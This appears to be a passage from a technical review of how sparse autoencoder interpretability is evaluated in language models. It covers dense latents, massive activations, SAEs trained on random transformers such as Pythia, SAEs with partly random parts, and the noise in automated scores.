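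### The case that they have a role

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from SAE training or from the model's activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' directions from the model's activations. They then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect. The results were the same for two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

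So the activations contain something dense, and the SAE is responding to it. This does not show that each dense latent represents a feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. This makes sense because the pressure towards sparsity normally favours one set of directions over another. If all the latents in a group are active most of the time anyway, a rotated set can reconstruct the activations equally well with little loss of sparsity. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may be mixtures of the directions the model actually uses.

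Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. A pair is the natural way for an SAE to represent a quantity u that can be positive or negative, because a latent's activation cannot be negative. If one latent has direction d and activation max(u, 0), and the other has direction −d and activation max(−u, 0), then

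$$\max(u, 0)\,d + \max(-u, 0)\,(-d) = u\,d$$

Exactly one of the two latents is active whenever u is not zero, so one of them must fire on at least half of those tokens. Gao and colleagues also saw opposite pairs but suspected a failure of optimization, in which one latent cancels mistaken activations of the other. Cancelling requires both to be active on the same token, but the workshop paper reports that the members of a pair never fire together. This favours the first explanation, at least for the SAEs in that paper.

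Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense latents represent, using SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found six categories and set a numerical cutoff for each:

| Category | What the latent tracks | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | A main topic of the current text, which differs between texts | Steering shifts the topic the right way in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
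| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 0.2 of the latent's encoder weights, by length, lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 |
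| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The evidence for a role is stronger in some categories than in others. For one pair of nullspace latents, removing their direction made the model's predictions more confident. The effect probably arises in the model's last normalization step, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size. A large component that favours no particular token takes up part of that size and shrinks everything else, so the model becomes less certain. Holding the scaling fixed removed most of the effect, as expected under this explanation. But some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on confidence. The PCA label mainly describes geometry, and the latents in that category are generally not interpretable at first sight.

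The 21 alphabet latents in layer 25 make up 20% of that layer's dense latents, and nullspace latents make up another 40%. But overall, Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they cannot distinguish these from truly dense ones. The title of their paper is therefore too strong as a claim about every dense latent.

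### When the test is the problem

If a dense latent does have a role, a low score may reflect a limit of explaining latents by the text that activates them. The correct explanation of a position latent could be "more active later in the document", but a judge given a 32-token passage cannot tell where in the document it came from. The correct explanation of an alphabet latent might be "promotes tokens that begin with R". To apply this to a passage, the judge has to guess the model's next token, as with the latent for words about reputation.

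Context-binding latents are even harder to explain because they may have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in layer 12. In one text, one latent is active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one is active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other, then used a language model to judge which latent's activating examples the new text resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts.

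Explanations show the same pattern. The explainer wrote specific descriptions of one of these latents, such as references to a particular series of novels, when it was given five examples from a single text, but vague ones, such as lists of related items, when the examples came from five different texts. The usual scoring procedure draws its examples from many documents, so it will tend to produce vague explanations. The latent may still have one abstract meaning that the explainer did not identify, and Sun and colleagues do not rule this out.

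Latents with low scores do not necessarily matter less to the model. Quirke and colleagues sorted latents into groups by fuzzing score, with roughly the same total amount of firing in each group, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly every group had about the same effect on the model's predictions, and the only two that stood out had very high scores.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines the first principal component of a model's activations, the direction in which they vary most. In the middle layers of ten models, this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, mainly because a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. The study selects latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when each latent is set to zero, rather than by how often the latents fire. But it addresses a similar problem, in which a dominant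 part of the activations has no unique sparse description.

Let v be the dominant direction, a the strength of the activation along it, and u any direction at right angles to v. Two latents with directions tilted from v by an angle θ, one towards u and the other away from it, can reconstruct the activation exactly:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}(\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}(\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u) = a\,v$$

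The parts along u cancel, so training can produce any u. But removing one latent leaves an error of (a/2) tan θ along u from the other, which is 2.8 times a at a tilt of 80 degrees. Both latents will look very important, although u has nothing to do with the activation they reconstruct.

Real SAEs use dozens of latents in this way. Among the 50 most important latents in an SAE for GPT-2, only about 5% had a match in an SAE trained from a different random start. For ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation, the figure was at least 95% in every model tested. That penalty is higher for tilted latents, because they need larger activations to produce the same result. The training objective is therefore a large part of why these latents often lack a match.

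The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this change, 73% of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 had a match. The study also scored the 100 most important latents in eight models by detection, using random text for the non-activating examples. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, took turns as explainer and judge. The table shows the average AUROC before and after the change:

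| Studied model | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | Mistral explains, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.76 |

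Scores rose clearly in the first five models and fell clearly in Llama. The drop in Gemma-2-2B is borderline, and the small rise in Gemma-2-9B could be due to chance. For 100 randomly chosen latents, the average score changed by at most about 0.03 in any model, so a study that scored only a random sample would have missed nearly all of these changes.

The size of the gain depends heavily on which model writes the explanations and which one judges. In GPT-2, the gain was 0.26 in one arrangement and 0.05 in the other. The gain also depends on where the non-activating examples come from. When they came from text that activates a similar latent, and Mistral wrote the explanations, the gains in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B disappeared.

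In Llama, the latents that reconstruct the dominant direction fire almost only on the special token that begins every text. This pattern is easy to describe and recognize, which may explain the fall in Llama's average score. Only 3% of these latents had a match in another training run. If they raised the original average, some of Llama's best scores belonged to latents that a second run would not have produced.

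## Dictionaries trained on randomly initialized transformers

If an automated score detects what a model has learned, it should fall when the model has learned nothing. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, training an SAE on the random model's activations, and scoring the latents in the usual way. If these latents score as high as those from the trained model, a high score is not evidence of learning.

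A random transformer is still given real text, in which most common words are a single token. Each token enters the first layer as a fixed vector, called its embedding, so the activations carry information about the text even when every weight is random. The explainer has also been trained on English, so it can describe a latent that responds to "vegetables" whether or not the studied model has learned anything about vegetables.

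### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran this test on their one-layer model in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained a new SAE. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these latents. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text.

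Judged by the automated scores alone, the random model's latents would have looked more interpretable than the trained model's, because their median score was higher. The random model had more single-token latents, which the researchers defined as latents for which the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the top of the activation spectrum. The random model's single-token latents activated on the same token even at their weakest, which made them very easy to predict. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher, while the random model's scored about as low as polysemantic neurons.

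An average can hide such a difference. Suppose 60% of a random model's latents are single-token latents that score 0.95, and the rest score 0.55. In the trained model, suppose only 20% are single-token latents, which also score 0.95, and the rest score 0.75. Both models average 0.79.

The two models did differ when Claude used a latent's explanation to predict which tokens the latent promotes. Median accuracy was 50% for the random model, the same as guessing, and 74% for the trained one. Latents in a model with random weights have no sensible effect on the output, so no explanation could have helped. Human raters also scored the trained model higher, though partly because the rating scale gave points for sensible effects on the output.

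In a 2024 forum thread about this control, Joseph Bloom, who works on SAEs, suggested looking for highly nontrivial kinds of latents that do not appear in SAEs for random models, including random models that keep a real model's embeddings. But he pointed out that a trained model may need to represent the structure of its data. If an SAE finds such structure, it is hard to say what observation would show whether the model uses it.

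### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) carried out the test on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix | Learned |
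| Re-randomized throughout | Random, as above | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values, before any training | Starting values |
| Noise control | Learned | A fresh random vector every time a token occurs |

In the noise control, the word "record" has a different embedding each time it occurs, so the model receives no consistent information about which words are in the text. Heap and colleagues included this version as an example of failure and expected it to score at chance.

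The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, mostly web text, and placed SAEs at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. They scored 100 random latents from each SAE by fuzzing and by detection, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge, and reported AUROC.

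The study first appeared in January 2025. A revised version followed in January 2026 under the title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it that year.

### Scores by layer and model size

At every model size, the random models' latents scored much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's, on both detection and fuzzing. The results varied less from layer to layer in the larger models than in the small ones.

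The scores generally declined from early layers to late ones in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but showed no overall decline in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version's fuzzing scores fell noticeably in the later layers.

Heap and colleagues also published the individual fuzzing scores of 80 randomly sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B, two for each version at each of eight layers. Averaging these gives a rough idea of the numbers:

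| Version | Average AUROC, layers 0, 4, 8 and 12 | Average AUROC, layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomized throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each number is an average over only eight latents and has a standard error of up to 0.05, so the differences among the three random versions are not meaningful. In this sample, the trained model scored higher than the random versions in the earlier layers and lower in the later ones. Assuming that the higher-scoring SAE came from the trained model would therefore have been wrong in the later layers, where people expect to find the most abstract features.

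The full samples of 100 latents allow finer comparisons. Individual scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.12, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.017. The study could have missed a gap of 0.02 or 0.03, but not one as large as the gap between any of these models and the noise control.

The results do not seem to depend on a particular choice of SAE. Heap and colleagues tried dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the size of the activation vector on Pythia-160M, with 16 or 32 active latents per token, and the versions of the model kept their relative order. For two of the models, training the SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million gave qualitatively similar results.

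In one of these checks, the researchers trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries and four latents active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the usual ones, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions did more damage to its predictions. Their interpretability scores were still about the same, which is worrying in its own right. Severe undertraining did lower the score. SAEs trained on only 1 million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

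The other standard measures were little better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. SAEs for the random models reconstructed activations about as well as those for the trained model, and usually much better than those for the noise control. The step-0 models differed more from the trained ones than the re-randomized models did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and only the re-randomized models keep that change.

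A common measure of SAE quality is how much worse the model's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This measure cannot be used for comparison here because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so even a poor reconstruction does little to worsen its predictions.

### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the similar scores came from different kinds of latents, and they looked for a measure that could reveal this without anyone reading thousands of examples. Take the strongly activating examples that the explainer sees, and let p_v be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v. The token entropy is

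$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

It is zero if all the activation is on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. If it is split equally among four tokens, the entropy is log 4. The published values appear to be on a rescaled version of this measure, since even latents that respond to a wide variety of tokens have values of only about 0.5. Only the comparisons matter here. These are the averages for the same 80 latents:

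| Version | Average entropy, layers 0, 4, 8 and 12 | Average entropy, layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized throughout | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, the latents of the trained model and the random models are about equally tied to particular tokens. In the later layers, the trained model's latents respond to many more tokens, while the random models' latents still respond to one or a few. The study's larger samples show the same pattern. A random model's latents at layer 28 are much like those at layer 0. One responds to the ampersand, with an entropy of zero and a perfect score of 1.00. Another, at layer 24, responds to "vegetables" and scores 0.96.

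Some of the trained model's latents stand out because they have both a high entropy and a high score. High entropy alone is not a good sign, since the noise control's latents also have it because they respond to an arbitrary scatter of words. In the later layers, their average entropy is the same as the trained model's. One of the trained model's latents, at layer 16, responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, and has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. Another, at layer 20, responds to the beginnings of surnames and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. In the sample of 80, four of the trained model's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score of at least 0.8. None of the 48 latents from random models or the 16 from the noise control meet both thresholds.

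The larger samples for Pythia-6.9B also support this. In the random models, latents that respond to a wider variety of tokens tend to have lower scores, as expected if those tokens have no common theme. The correlation is weaker in the trained model because some of its latents respond to many different tokens that a single explanation covers.

Heap and colleagues call entropy an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is, and it can overestimate or underestimate abstraction. A latent that is active on "the" only in mathematical prose has an entropy of zero, although recognizing mathematical prose requires more than the current token. In the trained Pythia, a latent for "you" in text that gives advice or instructions has an entropy of only 0.06. The measure also uses only examples that activate the latent strongly, so if a latent responded strongly to one token and weakly to many others,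 it would miss the weak responses.

### Where the sparse structure comes from

The similar scores need an explanation, since a random network has not been trained to represent anything. Heap and colleagues propose two. The input may already consist of many sparse features in superposition, and the random layers preserve this structure, or the random layers may add such structure even to input that has none.

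The case for the first is easy to see for a single layer without a nonlinearity. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of sparse features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This has the same form as before, because the features are still sparse and each still has a direction, now a column of WD. An SAE can be used to look for the new directions in the same way as the old ones, and the argument is the same whether W is learned or random.

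Token embeddings, even random ones, fit this description very well. Each position has exactly one token, so token identity is an extremely sparse set of features. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the embeddings in the 6.9-billion-parameter model have 4,096 entries. Two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so each token's direction is almost at right angles to nearly all the others. These directions persist in the residual stream because each layer adds to the vector it receives. An SAE trained on a random model can therefore recover individual tokens at any depth.

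The SAE also needs enough latents to give each token its own. At 64 times the width of the residual stream, the dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the vocabulary, while the one for Pythia-70M has 32,768, fewer than one per token. This difference may partly explain why scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs get larger.

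For nonlinear layers, they used toy experiments. In the simplest, they drew three sparse features at random, mapped them into two dimensions, and passed the result through a small random network with a ReLU layer. In a plot of the inputs, points concentrate along arms, one for each feature. The outputs also lie along arms, with fewer points in between than before, so the network may have sharpened the structure.

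A larger experiment used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at a time. An SAE trained on these inputs recovered the true directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range and the dictionary was large enough. The researchers then passed the inputs through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features.

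Nobody knows the true directions in the outputs, so the researchers measured how sparse an SAE could be for a given quality of reconstruction. The SAEs did much better on the data with sparse features than on the noise before the random network, but the difference was small after it. The outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely whatever the input, which supports the second explanation. Real word vectors from an older method called GloVe showed a smaller advantage over noise than the toy data did. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

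Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control suggests that this depends on the measurement. Random layers that make any input look sparse could explain good reconstructions but not, on their own, high interpretability scores, because those also require a latent to have some consistent relation to the text. The noise control removes that relation, and its scores drop to chance. The control tests the second explanation only imperfectly, since its layers are trained rather than random. But the result fits the simpler account, in which the score of a random model's latent comes mainly from the identity of the token.

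### Whether the scores are mistaken

A latent that is active only on the word "vegetables" is interpretable. The explanation "the word 'vegetables'" predicts its activity almost perfectly, so it should receive a high score. For latents like this, a high score still supports the conclusion that the latent has one meaning, but the random-model test challenges the further conclusion that the latent reflects something the model has learned.

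The 80 published latents give an idea of how weak that step is. Of the trained model's 16 latents, 10 (63%) scored at least 0.8, compared with 37 of the random models' 48 (77%). Suppose somebody hands you a latent and you have to judge whether it came from the trained model or a random one. By Bayes' rule, learning that its score is at least 0.8 multiplies the odds that it came from the trained model by

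$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{trained})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{random})} = \frac{0.63}{0.77} \approx 0.8$$

With samples this small, the true ratio could easily be 1, which would leave the odds unchanged. However, none of the noise control's latents reached 0.8, so a high score is still good evidence that a latent has a consistent relation to the text.

A high score in a random model may not be deserved, since some of the published explanations are lists of words with nothing in common. One latent from a fully re-randomized model has an explanation that names "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", connects them unconvincingly, and scores 0.92. If the explanation is right, the latent is polysemantic, and this is another case where a list passes as an explanation.

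Other explanations do not fit the examples printed beside them. A latent described as responding to polite expressions of gratitude scores 0.95, but its five examples all contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". A latent said to respond to "rise" and "lock" scores 0.91, but it activates on "times" in all five of its examples. These latents may also respond to the words in their explanations, in examples the paper does not print. Alternatively, the judge may have scored well without much help from the explanation. If the same odd fragment is marked in many of the fuzzing examples, that could itself be a clue. The noise control would not reveal this effect, because its latents do not repeatedly activate on the same token.

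Explainer errors can also make scores too low. One random-model latent at layer 16 is active on "blind" in all five of its examples, but the explainer described it as responding to various nouns, often from medicine, commerce or everyday life, and it scored only 0.67. A better explainer would probably raise the scores of some random models further.

### How far the result goes

The result does not show that latents in a trained model are unlearned. A trained model also has to represent the current token, and it may use a latent for "vegetables" to predict the next one. Finding a similar latent in a random model shows only that the latent's existence and score are not evidence of such use. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random model contains, and their own entropy measurements are evidence against that claim.

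In the first version of the study, the authors took the similar scores to suggest that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. In the revised version, they attribute the problem to the evaluation methods and limit the finding to average scores and "certain conditions". The revised interpretation fits the data better. The authors also note that they tested one model family on one dataset and used the scoring software's default explainer. Pythia's largest model is small by current standards, and larger models may have a greater share of latents that respond to complex patterns. A better explainer might also help more with those latents than with single-token ones, most of which are already easy to explain.

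Much of the early reaction made similar points. A forum thread from early 2025, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, compares the finding to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to find activity in a dead fish. One reply attributes the similar scores to single-token latents, and notes that all three random-model latents printed in the paper's appendix at the time were of this kind. Another quotes a prediction that latents from random networks would prove "qualitatively much worse" than those from real language models. The entropy results largely support both points. But a high average score is still not good evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned, because the average does not distinguish trained models from random ones.

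Given the single-token explanation, one fix is to exclude those latents and compare the rest. In the one-layer model, the trained model scored higher after this exclusion. But the fix would require a threshold for what counts as single-token, and it would also discard latents that respond to one token only in a particular context. A random baseline is useful even without the exclusion. If a study reports an average score of 0.85 for a trained model and 0.83 for a random version of it, readers can see how little of the score depends on training the model. This baseline randomizes the model being studied and trains the SAE as usual, whereas the controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomize parts of the SAE.

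### A test that random models fail

SAEs for trained and random models do score differently when the test measures something a model could only have learned through training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, studied language models trained on text that lists only the moves of chess and Othello games. The rules determine the position after each move, so researchers can label each position with facts such as "there is a knight on F3" and check how well an SAE's latents match them. On these measures, SAEs for the trained models did better than SAEs for random ones.

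A single-token latent scores poorly on such a test. Suppose a knight moves to F3 and stays there for the next 20 points at which the researchers check the position. A latent that is active only on the move itself matches the fact "there is a knight on F3" at just one of those points. Even if it is never active at any other time, its sensitivity is 5% and its F1 score is about 0.1. The same latent would get an excellent automated interpretability score with the explanation "a knight moves to F3". To match the fact about the board, a latent has to stay active until the knight moves away or is captured, which requires the model to keep track of the game.

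The two tests differ in who chooses the concept. In automated scoring, the explainer generates whatever description fits a latent, so a simple latent gets a simple description and a high score. In the board-game test, the researchers fix the list of concepts in advance, and a latent that matches none of them gets no credit for being easy to describe. This test requires such a list to exist. Researchers can get one from the rules of chess, but nobody has a complete list of the features that a model of ordinary text should learn. An SAE could also do badly on any particular list because the model represents the same information in another way.

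## Dictionaries with random parts, and noise in the scores

A high score might still show that an SAE has found the right directions in a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by keeping the trained language model, fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest. If an SAE with random directions scores as high as an ordinary one, the score is not evidence that the ordinary SAE's directions are right.

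### Three partly random SAEs

The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They used JumpReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations in a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can have more active latents than others. For Gemma, each dictionary had 73,728 latents for activation vectors with 2,304 entries. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
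- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active, and the decoder learns.

To score an SAE, they picked 200 latents at random, leaving out any that were active on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 of the latent's top passages. A second copy of GPT-4o mini then judged 50 passages that activate the latent, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones that do not. The score is plain accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

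| SAE | Encoder | Decoder directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | Learned | 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Within a cosine of 0.8 of random ones | 0.88 |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random | Appears only in a chart, without a number |
| Frozen encoder | Random | Learned | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |

The frozen decoder would be a cleaner test of whether the directions matter, but the paper does not state its score. Even this baseline uses some information about the data, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which worked better than drawing them uniformly. The paper's tables for different layers and models also omit the interpretability score, so they do not show whether the gap is as small in Llama as it is between 0.88 and 0.90.

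### How random the closest baseline is

A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight constraint, but it leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to it, which training can choose freely. The learned part can therefore have up to 0.6 of the vector's length.

In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent that starts almost unrelated to some feature can therefore rotate 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine of about 0.6, which is 29 times the typical value for random directions.

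The paper calls such changes "vanishingly small adjustments". It argues that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. That calculation shows a soft-frozen latent will almost never point exactly along a feature, but it does not rule out a cosine of 0.6 with one.

Several latents that each reach 0.6 can also represent a feature well together. Suppose k of them turn towards the same feature, and their random parts are at right angles to one another. With the best choice of activations, the share of the feature's squared length that they fail to reconstruct is

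$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.36\,k}$$

This is 64% for one latent but 15% for ten. All ten would be active on the same text and could have the same accurate explanation, so each could get a high score.

The rest of the paper's results are consistent with the soft-frozen SAE having learned a good deal. It explains 79% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE and 43% for one whose directions are drawn uniformly at random and kept fixed. It scores 0.66 on predicting concepts from single latents and 0.73 on editing facts, while the fully trained SAE scores 0.72 on both.

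The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. A tenth of the way through training, the SAE explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while the cosines between its directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8. The soft-frozen baseline therefore resembles an ordinary SAE early in training more than it resembles a random dictionary.

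Longer training can make an SAE's directions more reproducible between runs, even after reconstruction has levelled off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measured how closely the directions from one training run match those from another. For a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but the match between runs kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries. With enough training, SAEs for one layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power is limited, the match can stay within 1.5% of the random level even though reconstruction appears to have converged.

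### The score depends on the encoder

Both decoder baselines train the encoder, which alone determines when a latent is active. A latent can therefore fire on exactly the right text even if its decoder direction is badly wrong, and an automated interpretability score tests only when the latent fires.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B from Gemma Scope, Google's public SAE collection. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents and ran the SAEBench interpretability test. The score was 0.790 before and after the shuffle. A measure of how cleanly the latents can edit single facts, which does use the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

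Chanin also replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept L0 almost unchanged. The interpretability score fell to 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge usually gets on this test by always answering no. Each of these scores is an average of three runs with 200 latents, and repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the drop is far too large to be noise.

This makes the near-tie in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* less surprising. The near-tie shows that an SAE can score about 0.9 even if its decoder directions cannot match the model's features exactly, so that score is not evidence that they match. The soft-frozen SAE still learned its whole encoder and part of its decoder, so the result does not show that arbitrary latents are as interpretable as learned ones. In the baseline with a random encoder, most latents scored below 0.7.

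The preprint's abstract concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, claims only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The interpretability results support this narrower claim.

### Why a random direction can look meaningful

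About 30% of the frozen-encoder latents still scored above 0.7, even though nothing in the data determined which directions they respond to. The best latents from the frozen-encoder and soft-frozen SAEs had descriptions such as names of sports teams, words expressing kindness, and expressions about future events and deadlines. The researchers suggest that in a dictionary this large, some latents will match concepts by chance.

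Chance alignments are weak, but a selective threshold can make them visible. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the value for a typical direction. Suppose the feature represents sports teams and is present on one token in 500. Suppose also that, when present, it is as strong as the rest of the activation vector combined, and that the rest behaves like random background.

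The background contributes an amount to the latent's input that varies from token to token. A sports team raises the input by 0.09 × 48, or 4.3, standard deviations of that amount. How well "sports teams" describes the latent then depends on where its threshold lies:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Share of sports-team tokens that activate the latent | Share of background tokens that activate it | Share of activations on sports teams |
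|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2.9 | 92% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 0.003% | 98% |

A latent with no threshold would appear to respond to everything. With a threshold of 2.9, half of its activations and nearly all of its strongest ones are on sports teams. An explainer given only the top 15 passages will write "names of sports teams", and a perfect judge using that explanation will score about 0.75 if the activating passages are a fair sample.

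Thresholds this selective are normal for these SAEs. With 160 of 73,728 latents active per token, the average latent is active on one token in 460.

The calculation also suggests why most frozen-encoder latents did worse. If the model has tens of thousands of features, a typical latent will have a cosine of about 0.09 with at least one of them, but the latent will do well only if that feature is also strong. If the feature were half as strong as the background, only about a quarter of its tokens would pass the same threshold.

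Real activations are less tidy than this example, and their structure can make random directions easier to describe, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. So even a description that predicts some of a latent's activity on new text is weak evidence that the latent's direction is special.

### Scoring the same SAE again

Small differences between SAEs, such as 0.88 and 0.90, mean little unless they exceed the noise in the score. The SAEBench test draws a new random sample of latents each time, and both the explanations and the judge's answers can vary. Chanin ran it five times on each of four public SAEs. In a second version, the 1,000 latents stayed the same across all five runs:

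| SAE | Average score | Standard deviation, new latents each time | Standard deviation, same latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, about 65,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 latents | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 Small, about 32,000 latents | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 latents | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The noise is small because the test averages over so many latents. Some noise remains when the sample of latents stays the same, so the language models that explain and judge also add some. Five runs are too few to measure precisely how much each source adds.

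To compare two SAEs that have each had one run, Chanin uses a t-test. If s is the standard deviation between runs of one SAE, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. The smallest difference that counts as reliable at 95% confidence is

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor of 2.78 accounts for s being estimated from only five runs. For the first SAE in the table, the result is 0.016.

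### Agreement with the truth, and with training

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some SAEBench measures for this using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared each SAE's benchmark results with how well it had recovered the true directions. Some measures did badly. One, which tests whether an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones at its standard setting.

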